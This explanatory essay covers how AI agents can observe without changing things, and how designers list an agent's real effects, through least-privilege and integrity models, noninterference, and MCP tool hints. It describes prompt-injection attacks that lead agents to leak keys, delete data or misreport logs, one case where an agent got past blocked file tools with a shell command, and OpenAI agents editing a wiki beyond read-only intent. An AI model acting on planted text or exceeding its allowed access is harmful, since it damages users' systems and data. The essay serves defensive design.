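# Separating what an AI system may observe from what it may change

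## What it means to observe without changing

Many AI systems are allowed to observe a great deal but change almost nothing. Engineers use them to monitor computer networks, factories and patients. These systems are appealing because a program that can't change anything generally can't do much harm, though that depends on what counts as a change. Three invented but ordinary systems illustrate the arrangement.

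Suppose a company runs 400 servers, each with log files that record requests, errors and logins. An AI model reads the logs to find out why the company's web pages load slowly. It may read every log and configuration file, but it may change only a report that goes to the engineer on duty. It cannot restart a server or delete a line from those files.

A chemical plant feeds temperature, pressure and vibration readings to a model that estimates when a pump will fail. The model may read every sensor and the maintenance history, but it may change only one number on a control room screen. It has no means of opening a valve.

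A hospital runs software that estimates each ward patient's chance of a serious decline in the next twelve hours. The software may read heart rates, blood tests and nurses' notes. It may write only the score into the patient's record and send an alert when the score is high, but only a doctor can order a drug.

The log reader is an agent, which is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a database query or a request to send an email. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the pattern as "repeatedly calling tools in a loop", and *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) gives the steps. A surrounding program passes the conversation so far to the model. If the model replies with a request for a tool call, the program makes the call, adds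 the result to the conversation and repeats the process. The model therefore only produces text, and the surrounding program does everything else. The pump model and the hospital score are simpler, since each turns measurements into a number and needs no tools, but the same terms apply to them.

Read access is permission to obtain information from a system. Write access is permission to create, alter or delete something, or to start a process. The output channel is the declared route through which the AI system's results reach people or other software, such as a report, a number on a screen, or a score and its alert. An effect is any difference the AI system makes to the world outside it, intended or not. Most of the difficulty comes from the difference between what a system is permitted to do and what effects it has, since a system with no write access can still have effects.

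### Why let a system see widely and change little

Broad read access makes these systems useful. Slow pages on one server may come from a fault on another, and a log reader confined to the first server would never find it. Broad write access increases the damage an agent can do when something goes wrong, because an agent that can run commands on all 400 servers can break them all with one bad command. If the agent can only file reports, it can still file a wrong one, but an engineer can check it.

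The rule behind this is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under it, a program gets only the permissions its task needs. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that if someone misuses a permission, investigators have fewer programs to examine. For agents, the right set of permissions can change from one request to the next. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. On that site, the agent needs only to open the issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of issue 745, the agent no longer needs any write access.

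The principle of least privilege limits what an AI system may read as well as what it may change. A system that reads logs, for example, does not need access to payroll records. These systems get more read access than write access because their tasks happen to require much reading and little writing.

Keeping write permissions few limits the damage from manipulation as well as from error. Prompt injection is text planted in material a model reads, which the model then treats as instructions. Logs are an easy place to plant it. Many web servers record the browser name sent with each request, and a visitor can replace that name with a sentence telling the agent to delete the backups. This can work because, as Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, text drives an agent's reasoning and planning, which blurs the line between code and data.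 Wider read access therefore lets more strangers put instructions in front of the agent.

Training the model to ignore planted instructions makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not rule them out. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a model acting as gatekeeper that correctly refuses forbidden requests 99 percent of the time, and note that attackers can exploit the other 1 percent. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Repeated attempts do not help in this way when the system lacks permission to take the action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce limits outside it, so that the limits hold whether a forbidden action comes from an attacker, a model's mistake or a misaligned objective.

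### Who learns and who alters

Security specialists separate confidentiality, which concerns who learns what, from integrity, which concerns who alters what. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) illustrates the difference with a payroll. Confidentiality keeps an employee from finding out the boss's salary, and integrity keeps the employee from changing their own. One set of controls will not protect both, as two models from the 1970s show.

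In *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a research contractor to the US Air Force, laid the mathematical groundwork for a model that protects secrets. In Sandhu's version, every program and file carries a confidentiality label, such as Secret or Unclassified. A program may read a file only if the program's label is at least as high as the file's. It may write to a file only if the program's label is no higher than the file's. The writing rule is meant to stop a Secret program, which may contain a hidden routine, from copying secrets into a file that anyone can read.

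These rules allow an Unclassified program to write to a Secret file, and Sandhu notes that it may damage or destroy the data. According to Purdue University's lecture notes *Integrity*, a program must read a secret to leak it, but it can put bad data into a file without reading anything.

Ken Biba, also at MITRE, took up the problem of bad data. His report *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) gives the example of a database of interstate roads. Many unimportant programs consult it, and the military's logistics depend on it in a national emergency. Everyone should be able to read the database, but almost no one should be able to change it. One confidentiality label cannot enforce both requirements. The database must have the lowest label for everyone to read it, and the Bell-LaPadula writing rule then lets every program with that label write to it.

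Biba responded by adding a second label, for integrity, and reversing the inequalities. Under his strict policy, a program may read only files with integrity at least as high as its own and write only to files with integrity no higher than its own. This prevents bad data from moving to a higher integrity level. Biba also proposed other policies, but Young reports in *Modeling Integrity* that only the strict one had much lasting influence.

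The log agent has a high confidentiality label because it must read sensitive files, and a low integrity label because strangers can plant text in what it reads. Each label has two levels, so there are four kinds of file, and the rules give the agent the following permissions for each.

| File | Confidentiality | Integrity | Bell-LaPadula alone | Biba alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
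| Server configuration | High | High | Read, write | Read | Read |
| Public status page | Low | High | Read | Read | Read |
| Agent's report | High | Low | Read, write | Read, write | Read, write |
| Public web forum | Low | Low | Read | Read, write | Read |

Bell-LaPadula alone lets the agent overwrite the server configuration, and Biba alone lets it post the configuration on a public forum. Enforcing both lets the agent read all four and write only its own report, as the company wanted.

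Biba also described a version in which a program's integrity label falls to the level of the least trustworthy thing it has read. If an agent starts at level 3 and opens a log line that a stranger supplied, at level 1, it may then write only to files at level 1. Under this rule, an agent that reads the open web or visitors' log entries would almost have to be able to read more than it can change. MITRE found this disagreeable for ordinary programs because a program could lock itself out of files it needed.

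Designers of AI agents still use both integrity and confidentiality rules. *SPA* (2026) presents them as complementary forms of control for agents built on language models. In Kim and colleagues' current version, the integrity rule allows an action only if the model's decision to take it rests entirely on trusted sources. The confidentiality rule lets data leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. An agent can satisfy either rule while breaking the other.

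### A definition of making no difference

Labels determine which requests to allow, but we also need to define what it would mean for a system to leave the world exactly as it was. The best starting point is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Users can be programs, and Goguen and Meseguer meant the idea to cover systems with manual parts, so a nurse, a pump controller and a database can all count as users.

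Picture a machine that is always in some state. Users give it commands, each command may move it to a new state, and in every state each user sees some output, such as a screen. Call the AI system *a*, and let E be its environment, meaning everyone and everything else that uses the machine. Adapted to this case, the condition is:

⟦w⟧ᵤ = ⟦P(w)⟧ᵤ for every w, and for every u in E

Here w is a history, a list of commands in order, each paired with the user who gave it, and u is one member of the environment. ⟦w⟧ᵤ is what u sees after the machine runs w from its starting state. P(w) is the same history with all of *a*'s commands removed, except those on the output channel. The condition means that removing everything the AI system did, apart from its declared outputs, would not change what any member of the environment sees.

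If the output channel is closed, there are no declared outputs to keep, so P(w) is the history of a world without the AI system. We can then say that a system "only observes" if, with that channel closed, the environment behaves exactly as it would without the system.

The formula, which concerns what the environment sees, implies the definition, which concerns how the environment behaves. The first part of any history is itself a history, so the formula holds at every moment along the way. If every person and machine sees the same thing at every moment, none of them has a reason to act differently, and the next command is the same too. The formula must hold for "every w" because a change may go unnoticed at first. If the AI system alters a file at noon and nobody opens it until Friday, a check at noon would find nothing, but the histories include the one where somebody opens the file on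 Friday.

In this example, an agent reads a server's log without changing what anyone else sees. The server keeps its three newest log lines, and an operator's screen shows them. A web program adds lines, and the agent's only command, *read*, copies the lines into its private memory. If the program adds L1 and L2, the agent reads, and the program then adds L3, the operator sees L1, L2, L3. The operator would see the same lines if the read were removed. Removing any number of reads, at any point in any history, makes no difference to the operator or the web program, because a read changes only the agent's memory and nothing they see depends on that memory.

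Suppose the server also records each read request as a separate log line, R, which is sensible security practice. The same history now produces L1, L2, R, L3. Only the newest three lines fit, so the operator sees L2, R, L3. Without the read, the operator would see L1, L2, L3. Because the views differ, this one history is enough to show that the system fails the test. The agent had no write access to the log, but its read pushed out L1, which may have been the error the operator was looking for.

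The designer fixes this by sending the R lines to a separate file that only an auditor opens. The condition then holds for the operator and the web program but fails by design for the auditor, so the designer removes the auditor from E and records the exception.

Whether a system passes depends on what counts as seeing. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the machine's output function contains all the information the system gives its users, and they leave aside whatever users learn by other means. Suppose the agent's reads slow the server, so that the operator's screen takes two seconds to refresh instead of a fifth of a second. The system passes if the designer's model of the screen contains only text, but fails if the model also includes the refresh time. Probably no real system meets the definition literally, since every read uses some electricity and processor time. The definition is still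 useful because a designer who applies it must list what the people and machines in E can notice, and defend whatever the list omits.

### Three ways an observer still changes things

Read requests can have effects, as the logged read did, and some requests that look like reads delete something or start a process. In these cases the formula fails even when the output channel is closed, and a designer may be able to find the fault by examining the machine.

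Information can also leak. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which text hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and then run ping, a command that checks whether another computer answers. The address lookup that ping performs carried the keys to the attacker. No file on the programmer's machine needed to change, but the attacker saw something new, so the formula fails if E includes outsiders. A designer who includes only the company's own staff and machines in E will find that the formula holds and miss the leak.

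The remaining route is through people and software that act on the outputs, and the formula gives no protection against it, however carefully the designer chooses E. Suppose the hospital's software shows a score of 0.82, a nurse calls a doctor, and the doctor orders antibiotics. The call and the order are commands that people gave, so they stay in the history when P removes the AI system's own commands. The comparison therefore holds them fixed, even though they might not have happened without the score. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, increases the system's influence through this route.

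MITRE's report calls this kind of harm an indirect threat and compares it to poisoning someone's food rather than attacking them with a knife. Biba's strict policy would block it by forbidding a high-integrity reader to open a low-integrity file. Under that policy, no doctor's software in the hospital could display the score. Opening an output channel is therefore a deliberate exception to the policy, and somebody has to do the checking that the policy would have made unnecessary. The doctor can do it in the hospital, but there may be nobody to do it in the chemical plant. If an engineer connects the failure estimate to a program that stops the pump whenever the number passes 0.9, the model can stop the pump, regardless of its listed permissions.

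## Listing everything the system can affect

Besides a list of permissions, the designer needs an effect inventory, which records everything the AI system can alter, directly or through other software. The pump model's permissions alone would not show that it can stop the pump. Even an AI company can be wrong about what its own agents can alter. In September 2026, researchers found that OpenAI agents had edited a public wiki more than 15,000 times, although the company intended them only to read the web, as reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) and *OpenAI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026).

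### Building the inventory

The designer starts with the configuration of the program that surrounds the model, since this determines which tools the model can call. The list should include any tools that came with that program, such as one for saving notes, and anything the program does automatically, such as keeping a log.

The designer next lists the credentials, which are the passwords and keys that the tools use to log in to other systems, and records what each one permits. This may be far more than the tool normally does. For example, a log search tool might log in to a database with an account that can also delete tables. Even if the tool has never sent a delete command, a bug or a cleverly written search term could produce one.

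Some tools need several rows because their effect depends on the arguments, the details the model fills in when it calls the tool. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. An attacker plants text proposing a payment of the same amount, through the same tool, to a different account. An inventory with one row for "payments" would treat the two as equal. If the argument is free text, such as a command to run on a server, nobody can list every case, so the row has to record everything the credential permits.

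For each row, the designer needs evidence of what the tool alters. The best evidence is the tool's code, including any code it calls. Running the tool on a copy of the system and comparing the copy before and after also helps, though this misses effects that appear only with untested arguments. A vendor's assurance or a name like *get_status* is not evidence. Without evidence, the designer records the tool as a write.

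This rule is strict because one mistake can do much more damage than the other. If a designer wrongly records a read as a write, the agent goes without a useful tool until somebody checks the code, but if the designer records a write as a read, the company may lose a database. Suppose the check takes one hour and reliably finds any hidden write, while the damage from an undetected one takes 200 hours to repair. The check is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a hidden write is above 1 in 200.

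The inventory should also record whether anyone can undo each effect. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with a travel budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, and together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. In another example, a company withdraws an offer after a supplier has already acted on it, and the withdrawal doesn't undo what the supplier did. The designer therefore has to ask both whether a change is reversible and who might act on it before someone reverses it.

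### "Safe" requests on the web

Labels are a poor substitute for listing everything a system can affect. A well-known example comes from HTTP, the standard that browsers and other programs use to request pages from web servers. Each request names a method, such as GET, which obtains a page, or POST, which submits something. The current version of the standard, RFC 9110, classes GET as "safe", which means that the method's defined purpose is essentially read-only. A program that sends a GET request does not ask for or expect any change on the server.

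The word "safe" therefore describes what the sender asks for. What the request actually does depends on the site's code, and if programmers attached a deletion to a GET request, the request deletes something. The HTTP standard also allows some side effects. A server may log every GET request, and the method still counts as safe even if the log eventually fills the disk and the server fails.

In May 2005 Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by loading pages before the user clicked on them. Within days, users of web applications made by 37signals, a Chicago company, complained that their accounts had disappeared (Hicks, 2005, *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*). 37signals found that Web Accelerator was following links on its pages, including links that deleted things. Many sites asked people to confirm a deletion, but loading the link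 in advance bypassed the prompt (Willison, 2005, *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*).

Google and 37signals had each made an assumption about the other. Marissa Mayer of Google said that the accelerator skipped any link with a question mark in its address, on the assumption that links that perform an action usually have one. Jason Fried, 37signals' president, admitted that a deletion should technically use a button instead of a link, but said that many sites depart from the standard. Willison pointed out that under the standard at the time, GET requests only "SHOULD NOT" do more than retrieve, which is weaker than a prohibition. RFC 9110 is stricter and requires a site's owner to disable unsafe actions for GET requests. An agent's developer still cannot tell from outside whether the owner has done so.

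An agent that opens links to investigate a slow website poses much the same risk as Web Accelerator, which did its damage in password-protected applications, where it acted with the user's own login. A visitor who isn't logged in and follows a "delete" link usually gets only a login page, so the inventory should record whether a tool that fetches pages is logged in anywhere.

A wrong label can also multiply the damage, because other software relies on it. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, proposes a new method for long queries and declares it safe so that programs can repeat a failed request automatically. If a site's programmers attached a payment to that method, a program retrying over a poor connection could make the payment several times.

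### Reads that change something

Most databases accept commands in a language called SQL, in which SELECT retrieves data while UPDATE and DELETE change it. An agent limited to SELECT may still be able to change things, because a SELECT command can call functions that do. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, *SELECT pg_terminate_backend(4821)* disconnects whoever is using connection 4821, if the agent's account has permission to do that. *SELECT nextval('invoice_number')* uses up an invoice number. A company's own programmers may have added many more such functions.

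Even a query that calls no functions takes a lock, which stops other users from restructuring a table while the query is reading it. Suppose that at 12:00 an agent starts a ten-minute query that only reads a shop's table of orders. At 12:01 an engineer tries to add a column. That command has to wait for the agent's query to finish, and PostgreSQL makes every later request for the table wait behind the engineer's command. Unless somebody has set a time limit, customers cannot place orders until 12:10.

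Heavy reading also slows a system down for everyone else, and the effect is larger than people tend to expect. Suppose a database can complete 50 queries a second and receives 40. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with random arrivals and random service times, the average time to get an answer is 1 divided by the spare capacity:

1 / (50 − 40) = 0.1 seconds

If an agent adds 8 queries a second, traffic grows by a fifth, but the average wait becomes 1 / (50 − 48) = 0.5 seconds, five times as long as before.

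Automated readers can easily generate this much traffic. *google web accelerator and the dangers of prefetching*, a blog post about Google's program, describes a visitor who looks at 2 pages while the accelerator downloads 80. A larger case came to light in October 2026. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents may have contributed to a partial outage of its Wikidata Query Service, a public database of facts (Business Standard, *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May*, 2026). During the outage, half of outside queries timed out (Novaknown, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill*, 2026).

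Some reads change things that people or other programs rely on. When a program opens an email in a shared mailbox, the mail server usually marks it as read, and an engineer who sees the mark may assume that a colleague is dealing with it. IMAP, a common standard for reading mail, lets a program fetch an email without marking it as read, but the tool's programmer has to choose that option. Message queues, which hold jobs until a program is free to do them, often hide or remove a job once something has taken it. If an agent takes a failed job to examine it, the program that should retry the job may never see it.

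The agent's own records belong in the inventory too. Many agents save notes for later sessions, and Li and colleagues warn that text from an untrusted source can return to the agent through these notes. A sentence that a stranger plants in a log on Monday may go into the agent's notes and influence its report on Friday. Logs of the agent's activity also take up disk space. If the surrounding program stores 2 megabytes for each tool call and the agent makes 5,000 calls a day, the logs grow by 10 gigabytes a day and fill 200 gigabytes of free space in 20 days.

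Saving a file can set off other software. Many companies have programs that watch a folder and act on whatever appears there, for example by publishing it or installing it on a server. An agent that is only allowed to save text files in such a folder can therefore cause anything the watching program does with them. The agent's permissions don't show this, so the designer has to check which programs read from each place the agent can write to.

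### The hints in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. A server is a program that offers tools, and a host is the application that runs the model and forwards its tool calls. Since March 2025, server developers have been able to label each tool with four hints about its behaviour.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing |
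|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| Destructive | The tool's changes may delete or overwrite something, not only add to it | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | True |

The defaults are cautious and treat a tool without hints as a possibly destructive write, as the designer does in the inventory. The destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that are not read-only. An idempotent tool can still do harm. Deleting a file, for example, is idempotent because a second deletion changes nothing more. The idempotent hint is useful when a call gets no reply. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that pays an invoice and receives no acknowledgment. If it tries again, it may pay twice, a risk that an idempotent tool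 would remove.

The protocol's designers disagreed about whether such hints are worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked how a host could use a flag that it cannot trust. Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore hints from untrusted servers. The objection is serious because a malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files. But a company that runs its own servers has good reason to trust their hints. The designers compromised by keeping the hints, requiring hosts to distrust them unless the server is trusted, and letting each host decide how much weight to give them. In March 2026, a post on the Model Context Protocol blog said of the hints, "They aren't enforcement," and advised anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or run the tool in a confined environment.

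Many tools have no hints. In July 2026 Trofimov and Novikov collected the hints of 98,291 tools from servers in the protocol's official registry, and 26 percent of the tools had none. Excluding one publisher, which supplied 45 percent of the tools and filled in all four hints on every one, raises that share to 47 percent. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 59 percent of 2,766 tools from a random sample of servers had no hints.

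Missing hints would do little harm if hosts applied the cautious defaults, but few do. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined the code of 41 hosts and kits for building them. In 39 of these, marking a tool as destructive made no difference to whether the user had to approve a call. They then paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 finished applications in the group, and in 61 percent of the pairs nothing required a person's approval. If the applications had required approval for every tool not marked as read-only or non-destructive, that share would have fallen to 5 percent. The tools in those remaining pairs had hints that wrongly marked them as safe, which no default can catch. Users would also have seen many more unnecessary prompts, because the share of tools prompting the user among those that looked destructive but were not would have risen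 from 33 to 83 percent.

Tools also come with a plain-language description, which the model uses to choose between them. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare 19,200 descriptions with the code behind them. They call a description inconsistent if it gets the tool's function wrong or leaves out any effects of running the tool. In one illustration, a tool described as a weather query also stores the city, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service.

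Shi and colleagues found inconsistencies in 9.9 percent of the tools. The most common fault was a description that promised more than the code could do, so 9.9 percent is not the rate of hidden writes. But if even a tenth of the inconsistencies were hidden writes, their rate would be about 1 percent, twice the 0.5 percent at which the one-hour check became worthwhile.

### An inventory for a server-monitoring agent

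The company with 400 servers believes its log-reading agent can change only the report it writes. An engineer goes through the agent's ten tools and produces this inventory. The tools and findings in this example are invented.

| Tool | Claimed effect | Actual effect | Reversibility | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *search_logs* | Reads log lines | Adds a line to a separate audit file for each search | No need to undo | Keep |
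| *read_config* | Reads configuration files | As claimed; the engineer read the code | Nothing to undo | Keep |
| *get_metrics* | Reads processor and memory use | Slows the metrics server when the date range is long | Load ends with the query, but alerts may arrive late | Keep, with a limit of one day per query |
| *run_sql* | Queries the database | Anything its account permits, including disconnecting users | Depends on the command | Replace with five fixed queries |
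| *fetch_page* | Gets a web page | Follows any link while logged in as an administrator, including "restart" | Nobody can undo a restart | Keep for three status pages, without the login |
| *read_alert_mail* | Reads alerts in the team's mailbox | Marks each alert as read for the whole team | Easy to unmark, but an engineer may already have skipped the alert | Change to a request that leaves the mark alone |
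| *view_failed_job* | Shows the next failed job | Removes the job from the queue | The agent could put it back, but only late and out of order | Replace with a tool that reads a copy |
| *health_check* | Runs a "read-only" test on a server | Unknown; the vendor does not share the code | Unknown | Treat as a write and remove |
| *save_note* | Stores notes for the agent | Can carry planted text into later sessions | Easy to delete, but not what followed from it | Keep, and erase after each session |
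| *write_report* | Saves a report in a shared folder | A script publishes new files from the folder on the customers' status page | Easy to take down, but customers may have read it | Keep, but use a folder that no program watches |

Eight of the ten tools are described as read-only. The engineer could confirm this without qualification for only one, *read_config*. The audit lines from *search_logs* are harmless, but several of the other effects the engineer found could cause or prolong an outage.

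Most of the decisions in the table keep the useful part of a tool and remove the rest. The agent probably needs only a few facts from the database, such as which queries are slowest, so five queries that an engineer has written and checked can replace a tool that accepts any command. The limit on *fetch_page* also helps prevent leaks, because an agent that can request any address can send out company information by putting it in the address. Software outside the model has to enforce each decision.

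The decision on *health_check* is the most likely to cause an argument, because the tool may well be harmless and the engineers might miss it. The vendor could offer to make the tool refuse to run unless a new setting, *confirm*, is true, but that would not help if the model can fill in the setting itself. Yao and colleagues tested a tool of this kind, which deleted notes only when *confirm* was true, and planted text that told the agent to delete a note the user wanted to keep. In the version where the planted text did not mention the setting, the models attempted the deletion 169 times, and in 127 of those attempts they set *confirm* to true and the deletion went through. An agent can get the tool back once the vendor shares the code or the engineers have tested the tool thoroughly on a spare server.

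The inventory also goes out of date. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, notes that the protocol gives hosts no built-in way to check that a tool still behaves as it did when it was approved. An attacker who takes over a server can change an approved tool weeks later. The catalogue recommends pinning each server to an audited version. The company should redo the relevant rows whenever it changes a version or a credential. The last row of the table would also become wrong if another team wrote a script that watches the agent's new report folder, even if nobody had changed the agent or its tools.

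## Deciding what the system may read

The engineer who checked the log-reading agent's tools approved *read_config* because opening a configuration file changes nothing on the server. But configuration files often contain database passwords, and an agent that reads such a password has it for the rest of the session. The designer therefore has to limit what the agent can read as well as what it can change, even if the limits on changes work perfectly.

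### What wide reading costs

Agents often read more than their tasks require, even when nobody is trying to trick them. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 1,182 invented tasks, such as looking up two of a patient's laboratory results. Each task could be completed by reading only what it required. In the laboratory example, the agent could request just the two results or the whole record, which also held a national identity number and a home address. Llama-3.2-3B took in private information it did not need in 7 percent of tasks, the lowest rate, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 52 percent, the highest. Agents that completed more tasks generally over-read more, but GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and over-read in only 21 percent. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may be quite different.

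Instructing the agent to respect privacy helps only partly. The instruction cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's over-reading rate from 48 to 36 percent, and more than half of the over-reading remained in all five models that received it. Confidentiality warnings inside the records helped even less. Five of the ten agents disclosed private facts noticeably more often in cases with warnings than in cases without them, and only three did so noticeably less often.

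Records that are harmless on their own can also reveal something private when combined. One group of tasks in *PrivacyPeek* let agents retrieve a customer's individual purchases, from which they could infer a pregnancy. Removing names protects only weakly against this. Suppose an anonymous survey of 200 employees records each person's department (one of 10), age band (one of 5) and year of joining (one of 8). There are 10 × 5 × 8 = 400 possible combinations. If the employees are spread over them at random, the chance that nobody else shares a given person's combination is (1 − 1/400)¹⁹⁹, or about 61 percent. An agent that can also read the staff directory can identify who gave most of the answers.

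Being able to read some records is as good as having write access. For example, anyone who can read a password-reset email can usually take over the account. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2026) describes an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool, in which a web page led the agent to collect the keys to a cloud computing account. The agent's file-reading tools blocked access to the file that held the keys, so the model ran a general-purpose command that printed it. An inventory should therefore treat every key the agent can read as one it is allowed to use. If an agent must see keys, Willison advises using keys to test accounts with strict spending limits.

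Wide reading also exposes the agent to more prompt injection, because strangers can write other parts of a log besides the browser name. *LogJack* (2026) points out that applications commonly record whatever input caused an error. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) adds that attackers can choose the names of stored files and the details of their own requests, and that the decoy files security teams set up to attract intruders give attackers more places to write.

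Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested such text on a system with no tools. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, log entries that recorded attacks, and added text to fields an attacker would control. When the added text was written as a security administrator's statement that the entry was harmless, the model labelled 68 percent of the attacks benign. Summaries were easier to corrupt. Text that imitated the end of the log, followed by a verdict of "benign", succeeded in 96 percent of cases, usually because the summary omitted the attack or played it down. Restricting the model to fixed templates lowered this rate only to 38 percent. Newer models probably resist these tricks better, but an intruder who wants an engineer to overlook a break-in needs only a misleading summary.

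Attackers can mislead an agent without planting any instructions. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a coding agent that recommends software libraries according to how often they have worked. An attacker sends false reports that the secure libraries fail and a malicious one works. Training the model to ignore instructions in its data would not help, because the reports contain none. The company could instead compare the events its programs sent with those that arrived, or check whether a single customer supplied most of the failure reports.

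### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Planted text can lead to data theft when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). A connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, provided all three. An agent using it could read public comments from anyone, read the user's private code, and publish proposed changes where an attacker could see them. Willison recommends removing one of the three. He thinks external communication is usually the easiest to give up, because an agent that can't read private data, or can't read outside text, is often of little use.

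Designers still need this remedy for now. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test in which a contractor made 720 attempts to trick its newest models in Claude Code, and none succeeded. If those attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the true success rate would be below about 0.4 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But real attackers change their methods when they fail. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes how researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences this way. They got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Willison wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's result, and until it arrives designers should not rely on the model alone.

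The trifecta concerns stolen data, so it does not cover an agent that wipes a database on a stranger's orders. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, covers changes as well. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
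- It can change state or communicate externally.

A session lasts as long as the model keeps the same text in its context. An agent that needs all three properties in one session needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta gives a hypothetical example of each pair of properties.

A travel assistant reads the web and can access the customer's private details, so Meta restricts what it can do. The customer must confirm every booking and payment, and the assistant may open only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones it composed itself.

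A research assistant reads the web, fills in forms and sends requests to any site. It gets little private information beyond the user's question, and its browser is not logged in to anything.

A programming agent has access to a company's live systems and can change them. Meta restricts what the agent reads with software that filters material by author. People review anything the filter may have blocked by mistake.

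Like the travel assistant, the log-reading agent reads both private files and text from strangers. Under the rule, it should therefore neither change anything nor communicate externally, which is another reason to let it only observe. Even its report could leak data. Willison describes how an attacker could exploit Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. The emails could include images stored on outside websites, and when the user opened an email, the request for the image carried data to the attacker. The log agent's report should therefore be plain text, with no images or links.

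An agent can also move from one pair to another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent searches the internet, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because text from the internet may still influence the agent.

Willison liked the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair "safe". He pointed out that an agent with no private data may still do harm if it reads untrusted text and can change things. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" means any system that matters, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without access to such systems can still make changes, but only in places such as an isolated test environment. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

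Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection only if designers interpret "sensitive" broadly. He described the systems that matter as those critical to the security of the agent's user. The German wiki that OpenAI's agents edited was probably not critical to the security of anyone at OpenAI, but it mattered to the people who ran it. A designer should treat a system as sensitive unless its owner has agreed to let the agent change it.

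Even with this weakness, the rule gives designers a check that does not depend on the model recognising an attack. If an agent lacks one of the properties, planted text can't lead it all the way to stealing private data or sabotaging an important system. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege and warns that it does not cover an agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers. For example, Pandey and Bhujang's system satisfied the rule but still produced corrupted summaries.

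### How fetching a page gives data away

A tool for fetching web pages also lets an agent send data out. To get a page, a program has to send the page's address to a server, and the address can contain data, such as search terms after a question mark. If an attacker plants text that leads an agent to request a page from the attacker's site with a customer's phone number in the address, the attacker can read the number in the server's log, whatever page comes back.

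The user may see no sign that an agent has leaked data. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on a small model to summarise web pages with instructions hidden in their titles and descriptions. In 480 runs, the agent sent out private data about 89 percent of the time, and checks on its final answer missed 95 percent of the successful attacks. Simple filters that examined one request at a time also missed data split across several requests.

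A much more widely used agent had the same weakness. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which writes long reports from many sources. If a user had connected the agent to Gmail and allowed it to browse, one malicious email could make it leak private data from the inbox. The user did not have to click anything and saw nothing unusual. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so security software at the user's company could not detect the leak. Radware reported the flaw in June. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on September 3.

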